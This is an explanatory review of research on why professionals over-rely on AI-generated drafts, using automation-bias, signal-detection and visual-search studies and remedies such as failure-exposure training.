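# Keeping professionals sceptical of AI-generated work: training, incentives and workplace culture

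## What uncritical acceptance of AI work is and how it is measured

Many professionals now review work they once produced themselves. AI systems draft letters, contracts, diagnoses and computer code, and a person decides what to accept, correct or discard. Suppose a patient writes to her doctor to ask whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. An AI system drafts a friendly, well-organised reply saying she can, and the doctor reads it, notices nothing wrong and sends it. But the patient takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and ibuprofen raises her risk of a serious bleed. The doctor knows about this risk and could have opened the patient's medication list with one click.

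A brief on AI from AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, describes the same change of role. Clinicians turn from decision-makers into reviewers, and this works only if they review well and consistently, which they do not always do. Lawyers have this problem too. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) notes that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned lawyers for filings that contained citations invented by AI. Correct and invented answers can be equally fluent and confident, so reviewers can tell little from how a text reads.

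### Bias, complacency and the errors that follow

Research on automation, which long predates today's AI systems, has two terms for what happened to the doctor. *Automation bias* means giving an automated system's output more weight than the available evidence warrants. *Automation complacency* means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes require, usually after it has worked well for a while. A complacent doctor never opens the medication list. A doctor with automation bias opens it, sees the warfarin, and sends the draft anyway, assuming the system took it into account.

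In practice the two faults overlap. Someone who overrates a system has little reason to check it, and nobody can tell from the sent reply alone which fault produced it. AHRQ defines automation bias more loosely, as a tendency to over-rely on automation, which doesn't separate the cause from the result. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A rule that every doctor must open the medication list would help the complacent doctor but not the other.

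Sending the wrong reply is a *commission error*, which means acting on a system's wrong output. An *omission error* means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. A doctor makes an omission error if the clinic's prescription-screening software misses a dangerous drug combination and the doctor assumes the combination is safe because there was no alert. Experimenters find commission errors easier to count, since an omission leaves no output to accept or reject.

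Two further terms describe behaviour, whatever its cause. *Over-reliance* is accepting AI output that is wrong, measured as the share of wrong outputs a person accepts. *Under-reliance* is rejecting AI output that is right, measured as the share of right outputs a person rejects. Asking people how much they trust a system is no substitute for these measures. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments and concluded that stated trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

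Blanchard and colleagues distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it against another source) and reliance (letting it affect the decision). A lawyer can doubt a citation but file it anyway because the deadline is an hour away, or look it up and still miss that the AI misdescribed the case. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few directly measured scepticism or verification. So when over-reliance falls in an experiment, it is often unclear whether people doubted more, checked more or checked better.

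### How experiments count acceptance

In the usual experiment, participants work through a series of cases and see an AI system's answer to each. The experimenters know which answers are right and make sure that some are wrong. They then count how often participants accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. A single acceptance rate would not show whether participants can tell the two apart, because a person who accepts 90% of the answers may have rejected exactly the wrong ones or the same number of right ones.

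In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind with 208 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Each participant judged eight claims from fact-checking websites. An AI system gave a verdict and a certainty score for every claim, and some participants also got an explanation. Participants could click to open two source documents for each claim. They could then use the AI's verdict or ask for more research.

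The researchers chose that question after a pilot in which they asked people whether the claim was true. Participants tended to read the documents and ignore the AI, so the researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit. Acceptance rates therefore depend partly on how firmly a study steers participants towards the AI. On the usual measure, asking for more research when the verdict is right also counts as under-reliance, though a careful fact-checker might consider it prudent.

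Acceptance is also ambiguous because a person who accepts an AI's answer may have reached the same answer alone, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out. To separate agreement from influence, experimenters ask for the participant's own answer first, then show the AI's answer, then allow a revision. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of their 22 studies. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lists four informative outcomes of the procedure. If the person was right at first and the AI wrong, the person either keeps their answer (correct self-reliance) or switches to the AI's (over-reliance). If the person was wrong at first and the AI right, the person either switches to the AI's answer (correct AI reliance) or keeps their own (incorrect self-reliance).

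Two-step experiments may well underestimate over-reliance in ordinary practice. Recording one's own answer first is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a procedure that makes people think before they can accept an answer. At work, people usually see the AI's draft first, as the doctor did.

The two-step procedure also changes what the percentages mean. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams that answered questions with help from AI systems, wrong advice misled the teams in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right, and they missed 3.9% of the chances to benefit from right advice. These figures can't be compared directly with one such as "participants accepted 60% of wrong outputs", because the denominators are different. The 1.7% is also an average, and over-reliance rose above 10% when several AIs agreed on a wrong answer.

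In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, mostly lay people or crowdworkers, and nearly half the studies used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. Such experiments can show that an effect exists, but they are a weak guide to its size among radiologists or auditors, who know more than crowdworkers and have more to lose.

### Why a study needs a group that works unaided

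Suppose that doctors in a trial reach the correct diagnosis in 85% of cases when they see correct AI advice and in 60% when they see wrong advice. The trial does not show that wrong advice lowered their accuracy by 25 percentage points, because nobody knows how the doctors would have done alone.

If unaided doctors reach the correct diagnosis in 80% of cases, bad advice lowered their accuracy by 20 points and good advice raised it by only 5, so the hospital should teach its doctors to resist the system's mistakes. If unaided doctors are correct in 60% of cases, bad advice did no harm on average, and the whole 25-point gap between good and bad advice comes from the help that good advice gave. A campaign to make doctors ignore the system would then lose that benefit without preventing any harm on average.

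Researchers can tell which of these is true only if a comparison group does the same cases without AI. In a two-step experiment, each participant's first answer partly serves this purpose by providing their own baseline. Many studies lack such a group. About 5 of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review tested advice against no advice. Warren and colleagues showed the AI's verdict to every participant, including those in the control condition, so their experiment can compare kinds of explanation but cannot show whether the AI left people better or worse informed than they would have been alone.

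Comparing decisions made with and without AI advice separates the benefit of correct advice from the harm of wrong advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets with more than 41,000 decisions, some by dermatologists and colonoscopy specialists and others by lay people who judged reviews, headlines or videos. Its estimates imply that when the AI was right, people who saw its advice were correct about 5.5 percentage points more often than people who did not, and about 5.3 points less often when it was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, its advice raised accuracy overall by roughly three points.

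### Two reviewers, and a measure of discrimination

Over-reliance and under-reliance have to be interpreted together, as an invented example shows. Two reviewers receive the same 200 AI outputs, of which 20 are wrong. Reviewer A works as usual, while Reviewer B has just heard a stern warning about AI mistakes.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, of 20 | 12 | 9 |
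| Right outputs rejected, of 180 | 10 | 45 |
| Over-reliance | 60% | 45% |
| Under-reliance | 5.6% | 25% |
| d′ | 1.3 | 0.8 |

B rejected 38 more outputs than A did, but only 3 of those 38 were wrong. A random sample of 38 outputs that A accepted would be expected to include two or three wrong ones, so B's extra strictness was hardly better than chance at finding mistakes. A manager who counts only the errors that slip through will miss this and conclude that the warning worked.

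B lacks *discrimination*, the ability to tell right output from wrong, which is different from a general readiness to accept or reject output. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise, distinguishes the two. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who supervise AI, treating the system's inaccurate or unfair outputs as the signal to detect.

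The idea is that every output leaves the reviewer with some impression of how sound it is. Right outputs tend to make a better impression than wrong ones, but impressions vary within each group, so the two groups form overlapping bell curves. The reviewer accepts any output whose impression is above some cut-off. d′ (pronounced "d-prime") is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. When d′ is zero, the curves coincide and the reviewer cannot tell right outputs from wrong ones. Moving the cut-off makes the reviewer stricter or more lenient but does not change d′.

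Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formula, which for reviewers of AI output becomes:

d′ = Z(share of right outputs accepted) − Z(share of wrong outputs accepted)

Z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. A share of 50% becomes 0, about 84% becomes 1, and shares below 50% become negative. Reviewer A accepted 170 of 180 correct outputs (94.4%) and 12 of 20 wrong ones (60%). Reviewer B accepted 135 of 180 (75%) and 9 of 20 (45%).

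A: Z(0.944) − Z(0.60) = 1.59 − 0.25 = 1.34

B: Z(0.75) − Z(0.45) = 0.67 − (−0.13) = 0.80

Plain accuracy is a poor substitute because accepting everything scores highly when errors are rare. A handled 89% of the 200 outputs correctly and B 73%, but someone who accepted them all without reading them would score 90%.

B stopped three more errors than A but made 35 more needless rejections, so B is the better reviewer where one missed error does more harm than about twelve needless rejections. Even then, a reviewer with A's discrimination could do better than B. By raising the cut-off until only nine errors got through, that reviewer would reject about 20 right outputs, against B's 45. This calculation assumes that the two bell curves have the same spread. A real study would also need more than 20 wrong outputs, because with numbers this small the difference between 12 and 9, and even the gap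 between the two values of d′, could be due to chance.

Real reviewers partly resemble both A and B. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, people whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to its answer in 34% of the cases where the AI was right and in about 20% of those where it was wrong. By the formula, those averages give a d′ of only about 0.4. These people were more stubborn than gullible, and they rejected a lot of good advice. Encouraging more distrust would have made them reject even more of it.

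The cut-off can also shift without changing the overall score. Benk and Miller gave 290 people word puzzles in which they had to judge whether a theme was present. Some worked without AI and others received its recommendations in various forms. Accuracy and d′ were much the same across the groups, but people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence before they said the theme was present. The participants were lay people and the signal was the theme rather than an AI's mistake, so the result does not measure how well professionals catch such mistakes. But it shows that equal accuracy can go with a different mix of errors, which matters wherever a false accusation and a missed culprit do different amounts of harm.

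Warnings in particular seem prone to making people rely less on AI without making them better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings about AI mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures in their review. In one of the experiments they discuss, Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a disclaimer and two other measures on 400 people. All three reduced over-reliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally failed to improve people's ability to rely on the right answers and reject the wrong ones. Another experiment lowered people's general trust in AI as a source, but specific false statements from AI influenced them as much as before.

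The sensible aim is therefore to check more closely where errors are likely or would have serious consequences, and less closely elsewhere. Reviewers can only do that if there is some sign of the error. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats the ability to notice the relevant cues as a precondition of successful monitoring. The doctor's cue was in the medication list, outside the draft, so reading the draft alone more suspiciously would not have revealed the error.

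Theories of attention, effort and responsibility suggest why people stop looking for such cues. In laboratory experiments, researchers can plant errors and record exactly who catches them, though the participants are mostly novices. Trials with doctors and consultants apply the same method to tasks closer to professional work. Workplace observation, surveys and records of failures cover ordinary practice, where usually nobody knows how many errors got through or how much good output people threw away.

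## Why people stop checking: theories of attention, cost and responsibility

The doctor who told a patient on warfarin to take ibuprofen could have opened the medication list with one click. Perhaps other patients were waiting, and the AI's drafts had been fine for months. Perhaps checking every draft seemed like more work than it would save. The doctor may have seen so few errors that another was hard to imagine, or may have felt that the AI's draft was in effect a decision already made. Several of these explanations could be true at once, but they call for different remedies, and each implies a prediction that an experiment could test.

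### Attention and workload

In an influential 2010 account, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency about automation comes from how people divide their attention. Someone doing several tasks at once cannot watch them all closely, so their attention moves away from whatever has been reliable and towards whatever needs it.

According to Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues in *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, complacency is most likely when a person has many tasks and uses a system that rarely fails and gives no warning when it does. People can then look straight at a fault without noticing it. More practice does not prevent this unless it includes system failures.

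If this account is right, people should miss more of a system's errors when they have other work to do, even if the system and its errors stay the same. The classic laboratory experiments on complacency made that comparison. The account also seems to imply that people whose only task is to watch should watch well, but Kennedy and colleagues' own results fit this prediction poorly.

In one experiment, 60 people who were not pilots were asked to land a simulated aircraft. A third flew it by hand, a third steered while automation controlled the speed, and a third only monitored the automation. About ten seconds before touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway. Of those who flew by hand, 75% failed to notice it, compared with 50% of those who shared the work with the automation and 85% of those who only monitored it. So people with very little to do missed the truck at least as often as people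 with a lot to do.

After the landing, the researchers asked everyone whether they had seen anything on or above the runway, which was a strong hint. Everyone then landed again, and this time a small plane crossed the runway. The miss rate fell from 85% to 45% among the monitors, but only from 75% to 70% among those who flew by hand. The monitors also reported more effort the second time. They apparently had attention to spare once they knew there was a reason to use it, while those flying by hand were too busy.

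Each group had only 20 people, and the plane may have been easier to see than the truck. The automation never failed, so the study tested whether people notice a danger while a machine does the work, which may differ from catching the machine's own mistakes. It still suggests that managers should find out how busy their reviewers are before choosing a remedy. An overloaded reviewer needs fewer duties, while one who has sat idle through hundreds of good outputs may get more from seeing a failure.

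### What a check is worth to the person who makes it

Most checks find nothing, and they all take time. Someone who weighs the two will check an output when

p × d × L > c

Here p is the chance that the output contains an error, d is the chance that the check finds it, L is the loss to the checker if the error gets through, and c is the cost of checking. (This d is an ordinary probability and has nothing to do with d′, the measure of discrimination.)

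Suppose that a check costs £10 in time and finds 70% of errors, and that a missed error costs the firm £2,000. If p is the probability that a piece of work contains an error, the firm gains from checking when p × 0.7 × £2,000 is more than £10, which is true whenever p is above about 0.7%. But the employee who does the checking loses only £100 from a missed error, perhaps through a smaller bonus, so the employee gains from checking only when p is above about 14%.

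When the error rate is between those two figures, the firm wants checks that the employee has no reason to make. If 3% of outputs are wrong, each £10 check saves the firm £42 on average but saves the employee only £2.10. This assumes that the employee bears the full £10 cost, for example because the firm sets a target for finished cases and allows no time for checking. An employee with spare time bears less of the cost, so the gap is smaller.

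The usual remedies change different terms. The table gives the rate of genuine errors above which checking pays, with everything else as before.

| Change | Term | Firm gains above | Employee gains above |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.7% | 14.3% |
| Training raises the share of errors found from 70% to 90% | d | 0.6% | 11.1% |
| A better tool halves the cost of a check to £5 | c | 0.4% | 7.1% |
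| The firm pays £200 for each error caught | L | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| The firm plants an error in one output in 20 | p | 0.7% | 9.3% |

Training in how to spot errors does little here. Even if it made every check perfect, checking would benefit the employee only if more than 10% of outputs were wrong. Training might do more by correcting the employee's estimate of the error rate, p, since people act on the rate they believe in. Tools that make checking easier, such as a medication list that opens beside the draft, help both the firm and the employee.

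Planted errors can have a larger effect than the table shows, because they also change L. The employee's £100 might be a one-in-ten chance that somebody traces the error, multiplied by a £1,000 penalty. The firm knows who missed a planted error. If one output in 50 contains a planted error and missing one costs the employee £1,000, each check saves the employee £14 on average from planted errors alone, and checking is worthwhile however good the AI is. Airports use a version of this when they insert images of weapons into luggage scans.

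The inequality also shows how a better AI system can let more errors through. Suppose that 20% of a system's outputs are wrong. The employee checks them all and finds 70% of the errors, so 6% of the outputs go out wrong. The supplier then halves the error rate to 10%. That is below the employee's 14% threshold for checking, so the employee stops and 10% of the outputs go out wrong. More errors get through than before until the system's error rate falls to 6%. Below 0.7%, even the firm loses money by checking everything, and a reviewer who checks less is no longer complacent.

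In practice nobody tells employees what p is, and they can't reliably estimate it from experience. If 2% of outputs are wrong and each check finds 70% of errors, about half of employees who check their first 50 outputs will find nothing wrong. Many of them will conclude that the system is safe, and once they stop checking they have little chance of learning otherwise. AHRQ also notes that organisations often bring in AI tools to reduce mental effort, and that clinicians may check less carefully to get that benefit.

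The inequality leaves out the cost of rejecting good work. A reviewer who becomes suspicious of everything will find more errors, which raises d, but will also send back more sound drafts. If one check in ten leads to a needless rejection that costs £30 to put right, that adds about £3 to the average cost of a check.

If people stop checking because it takes too much effort, they should check more when the stakes rise or checking gets easier, even if they learn nothing new about AI. Search experiments offer some support for this. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that monetary rewards reduced people's tendency to miss rare targets. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) cites an earlier experiment with the same result, in which participants were rewarded for correct responses and penalised for misses.

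### Why people miss rare errors

Research on visual search suggests that people get worse at finding things simply because those things are rare, even when looking is their whole job. This casts doubt on the cost account's assumption that people could find the errors if they looked.

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs of objects on a noisy background. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, a pattern psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. When tools were rare, people also gave up much faster on pictures without one.

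Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. When targets were rare, people demanded more evidence before reporting one. Their threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large shift, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report more extreme results and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them.

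With the same shift, someone who reviews AI output would accept more wrong outputs and reject fewer correct ones. That is partly reasonable. In signal detection theory, a person who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should report an error only when the evidence for one outweighs the odds against it. Those odds are even when half the outputs are wrong and 99 to 1 when 1% are. The leniency becomes a fault when missing an error does far more harm than rejecting a correct output. If it does 99 times as much harm, the best cut-off at a 1% error rate is the same as at a 50% error rate when both mistakes are equally harmful.

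Some of the laboratory effect may be nothing more than haste. Two years after the original experiment, Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, ran a similar one with 20 young adults. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The other ten could not, and they showed the usual pattern:

| Share of pictures with a target | Missed, no correction allowed | Missed, correction allowed |
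|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With corrections allowed, the remaining differences were not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that people often saw the target but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. Even without the correction key, people slowed down just after a miss, as if they had noticed the mistake. But with ten people in each group, a non-significant rise from 4% to 10% is weak evidence that rarity makes no difference.

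Evidence from medicine is mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a large 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. They note that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, whereas their own participants spent under three seconds on each picture. Kunar and colleagues cite a later study that did find the effect among medical professionals in a clinic. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices.

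A doctor who clears a queue of drafts at a few seconds each is closer to the laboratory task than a lawyer who spends an hour on a contract. A short delay before each message is sent might help the doctor catch some slips, but it would not help with an error the doctor never saw.

People miss extremely rare targets even more often. *The ultra-rare-item effect (2014)* reports that, in a game where players searched for 78 illegal items, detection fell in line with the logarithm of how often an item appeared. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice with the rarest items, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the gap.

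AI errors also vary in type. A system that is wrong in 2% of its outputs might invent a citation in only 0.1% of them, so a reviewer could be bad at spotting invented citations even if they are fairly familiar with errors in general. As systems improve, more types of error will become this rare.

If people miss errors because they are rare, they should catch a larger share when errors are more frequent, even if pay and workload stay the same. Laboratory evidence broadly supports this. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Jeremy Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including slowing people's responses and adding a second searcher. Only short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find more of the rare ones, but these bursts also increased false alarms.

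Feedback without the bursts may backfire. Among the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, the cut-off moved about one standard deviation further in those where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, such feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find, so people come to expect nothing. The studies may also have differed in other ways, but the result is a reason to doubt that a reviewer who hears "correct" after each of 99 sound drafts will be more alert for the hundredth.

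Kunar and colleagues tested feedback that stressed missed cancers. Sixty people without medical training looked through 500 mammograms, 20 of which had a cancer pasted in. After each block, some of them read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they themselves were missing about 40%, which was made up. They went on to miss fewer cancers than people without feedback but raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell cancers from normal scans did not significantly change. In another experiment, participants missed fewer cancers when the researchers had stressed the medical importance of the task. An employer could also stress the importance of a task, without deceiving anyone.

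### Responsibility without authority, and text that reads well

Professionals usually remain responsible for work that an AI system drafted. AHRQ calls the clinician the "final filter" and says that clinicians often have little insight into how the system reached its answer. David Woods, who studied how people work with machines, described this kind of position in the 1980s as a double bind. In practice the machine's answer determines the decision, but the person stays responsible for the result. The person can either accept nearly everything and take the blame for errors that were hard to see, or reject a great deal and lose the benefit of the system.

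Employees may also be blamed more for rejecting a correct output than for accepting a wrong one. Suppose an employee loses £300 for rejecting a correct output, because colleagues will ask why anyone ignored a system that is nearly always right, but only £100 for accepting a wrong one. The employee then does best to reject an output only when at least 75% sure that it is wrong. If a needless rejection costs the firm £20 and a missed error costs it £2,000, the firm would want the employee to reject any output with more than about a 1% chance of being wrong. An employee who thinks a draft is as likely to be wrong as right will therefore send it, against the firm's interests. This could explain why a doctor might see the warfarin and still send the reply.

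To test this, an employer could keep the penalties for missed errors the same but give some reviewers enough time and information to judge outputs, and let them reject outputs without justifying it. If the double bind is the problem, those reviewers should miss fewer errors. Woods's argument is about how organisations design jobs, and he does not estimate how large the improvement would be.

People may also check a text less when it is easy to read. Psychologists call the ease of taking something in *fluency*, and experiments have found that people are somewhat more likely to call a statement true when it is easy to read. The statements are usually trivia that participants can't check, so the effect may be smaller for an expert with the patient's file open. AHRQ describes two related habits among clinicians. They may look less closely at an output that confirms what they already suspected,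 and they may not think of a less common diagnosis once they have seen a plausible one.

Polished prose was at least some evidence of care when the author was human, since writers who got the facts wrong often got the sentences wrong too, but it is no such evidence in an AI draft. Researchers could give reviewers correct and incorrect claims, written either smoothly or clumsily, and measure whether clumsy writing reduces acceptance mainly of the incorrect claims.

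### Where the remedies conflict

The theories differ most clearly on the effect of penalties. According to the checking inequality, a larger penalty for missed errors should lead to more checking. If reviewers are in a double bind, a larger penalty gives those who lack the time or information to judge the work a stronger reason to reject whatever looks risky, or to keep a record that protects them. Within the same firm, penalties could work on the staff who can check and do harm among those who cannot.

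The theories also differ on the effect of experience. If people simply weigh costs, more experience with a system should make their estimate of p more accurate. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that experience with a system that works deepens complacency, and the search experiments suggest that accurate feedback on rare errors can make people more lenient.

Nearly all of these theories support planting errors, but for different reasons, and the reasons affect how an employer should do it. If planted errors work through incentives, the employer has to trace each miss to a person. If they work by making errors seem common, the employer has to plant many and tell reviewers about them promptly. If they work by teaching people what failures look like, a few realistic ones might do more than many crude ones. Planted errors also may not be the best use of the money. In a breast-screening experiment,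 *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

Theory alone cannot establish whether a tired solicitor finds 30% or 90% of invented citations, or what consequences that solicitor expects from missing one. Observing that people check less as a system improves does little to distinguish the attention, cost and rarity accounts, because all three imply it. To separate them, researchers have to hold the error rate steady while they change the workload, the reward or the reviewer's authority. It is uncertain how far results from visual search experiments apply to AI drafts, because the target in those experiments was on the screen, whereas the warfarin was in another file.

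## Laboratory experiments on automation complacency

In 1993, Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested the attention account's prediction about workload by having 40 people use a flight simulation on a personal computer. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. The participants had to catch the malfunctions that the routine missed.

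For some participants the routine's reliability stayed the same throughout, and for others it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant reliability caught roughly a third of the malfunctions the routine missed, compared with about four in five for those whose routine kept changing. Participants whose only task was watching the gauges did well.

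This result fits the attention account better than Kennedy and colleagues' runway experiment did, perhaps because these participants knew which gauges to watch and what a malfunction looked like, whereas the truck came as a surprise.

### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

In 1999, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether people perform better or worse with an automated aid. They had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, some with a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. The students knew that the computer could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. Students with the computer responded to 59% of the problems it failed to flag, while students without it responded to 97%. Students followed the computer's wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted them.

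Professional pilots made both kinds of error too. In a 1998 experiment by Mosier and colleagues, 25 airline pilots missed about half of the problems that the automation did not flag. Pilots also shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire message, and many of them later remembered supporting signs that had never appeared. In a 2001 experiment by Mosier's group, professional two-person crews were about as prone to these errors as pilots flying alone.

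*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes another study, by Sarter and Schroeder, in which pilots used an automated aid to deal with ice on the aircraft. The pilots made more correct decisions with correct advice than they did unaided, but they did worse than unaided when the advice was wrong, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that it was wrong. The harm was greater when the aid recommended an action than when it only reported where the ice was.

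### Looking without seeing

Much of what is known about training comes from Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin, which used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When a valve leaks or a sensor breaks, an alarm sounds and an automated aid proposes a diagnosis. Participants can check it by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. They usually need two to four readings to tell whether the diagnosis is right. Meanwhile, they have to record carbon dioxide levels every minute and respond to an icon that appears at random.

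In the first of two experiments by Manzey and colleagues, 56 engineering students learned to diagnose faults by hand. Fourteen then continued without an aid, and the other 42 used one of three versions of an automated aid. The researchers had warned those 42 that the aid was not perfect and that they should check each diagnosis. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students (43%) accepted it. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

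The experiment included an unaided group, so the aid's benefits and harms can be compared. When the aid was right, students who used it were correct almost every time, against about 91% of those who worked by hand. When it was wrong, 57% of those who used it were correct, against 93% by hand. Correct advice therefore raised accuracy by about 9 percentage points, and wrong advice lowered it by about 36. On these figures, the aid improves overall accuracy if fewer than about one in five of its diagnoses are wrong. Students who used the aid rejected almost none of its correct diagnoses, so their only problem was over-reliance.

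Eleven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to check it. But they spent no longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". Students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the diagnosis.

They followed it up in a second experiment, with 88 students, by stopping the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis and asking what the readings had been. Eleven students accepted it, for different reasons:

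| What the student had done | Students |
|---|---|
| Did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened them all but could not report them correctly | 4 |
| Opened them all, reported them correctly and still accepted the diagnosis | 1 |

The nitrogen flow had been far too low, but three of the four who misreported the readings said it had been normal, as it would have been if the diagnosis were right. They may have misremembered the figure to fit the decision they had just made, like the pilots who remembered signs of a fire, so the questionnaire can't prove that they never took it in. However, all but 4 of the 77 students who caught the error could recall everything they had checked.

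In the same way, a doctor could open the medication list, glance at "warfarin" without taking it in, and send the draft. The clinic's records would still show that the doctor had checked. Asking the doctor to type the name of any drug that could interact with ibuprofen might work better, because that is hard to do without reading the list.

The experiments also offer some evidence that people check less when checking takes more effort. Students opened 98% of the necessary readings when two were enough to check a diagnosis, but completed only 91% of the steps when they also had to operate the controls. The students whose aid carried out the whole repair after a single confirmation were the most likely to skip those extra steps. They also took about 21 seconds to settle on a diagnosis, compared with 28 for the others, although all three versions of the aid gave the same diagnoses.

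### Training with failures

The Berlin group's main proposed remedy was *failure-exposure training*, in which trainees encounter real or planted system errors during practice and learn whether they caught them. In its first experiment, with 24 participants, half of the trainees encountered some wrong diagnoses during practice, and the other half were only told that the aid could fail. Trainees who had encountered wrong diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. The effect on commission errors was less clear, because only about a fifth of all participants accepted the wrong diagnosis in the test. That was too few to show that the training prevented such errors unless they were split very unevenly between the groups.

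*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) reports a second experiment, which used a different failure. The researchers trained 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded for not following the procedure. They told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During practice, the aid stayed silent during two of the ten faults for half of the students and worked perfectly for the rest. Those who experienced the failures also had to write down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them how they had done after each 20-minute unit.

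During the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then stayed silent at the tenth. Of the students who had met silent failures in practice, 18% missed the tenth fault, compared with 80% of the students who had only heard about such failures. Those who had met them in practice had also checked the system more while everything seemed normal, making about 19 clicks a minute compared with 14.

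Three faults later, the aid again failed to flag one, and 18% of the students exposed to failures in training missed it, compared with 22% of the others. By then the others had also experienced one such failure, which seems to have worked about as well as the training. But they experienced it during the task itself, and in a real spacecraft a missed fault could be fatal.

At the last fault, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, which 74% of the students accepted. Training made no difference to how many did. Students who had learned that the aid could fail to raise an alarm watched for faults it missed, but they checked its diagnoses no more carefully than the others. According to Bahner and colleagues, students in the first experiment who met wrong diagnoses during practice did the reverse, checking diagnoses more but not watching the system more closely in quiet periods.

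Jürgen Sauer, Alain Chavaillaz and David Wastell tested the same idea in 2016 with 45 people and a one-week gap between training and test. Some trained with an aid that worked perfectly, some with one that missed faults and some with one that misdiagnosed them. Training with missed faults left people unprepared for wrong diagnoses, which they were very likely to accept in the test. Wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults did.

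It is reasonable for people to distrust only the functions they have seen fail. If a navigation app gives bad arrival times, that is no reason to doubt its maps. Bahner and colleagues think it is desirable for people to distinguish between a system's functions, and they recommend that training cover every function and every way it can fail. They also cite an older study by Muir and Moray in which distrust spread from one function to another, so people do not always make this distinction.

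Covering every failure is much harder for AI systems that write text. The Berlin simulator had few functions, but a language model can invent a citation, misstate a real case, leave out a recent ruling or apply the law of the wrong country. If lawyers learn as narrowly as the students did, a lawyer caught out by an invented citation will check that every case exists but may still not read it to see what the judge decided.

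### How trust falls and recovers

The 88-student experiment also tracked trust over time. Half of the students received a wrong diagnosis at the start. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one at the end. In *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010) explain the pattern they expected as two feedback loops. Each correct diagnosis increases trust and makes checking seem less necessary, and the habit of not checking strengthens itself as long as nothing goes wrong. A failure has the opposite effect, which they expected to be stronger.

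On a ten-point scale, students' trust fell sharply after an early wrong diagnosis and was still low five correct diagnoses later. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one wrong one, and during that time trust stayed slightly below that of students who had seen no failure. A second wrong diagnosis lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

Students who had experienced the early failure continued to check more than the others, even after their trust had largely recovered. They opened 97% of the necessary readings throughout, against 92% for the others, and did not take measurably longer. At the end, 2 of the 44 students with the early failure (5%) accepted the wrong diagnosis, compared with 9 of the 44 without it (20%). This is encouraging, but it depends on very few people. If one more student with the early failure had made this mistake and one fewer without it, the difference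 would no longer have been statistically significant.

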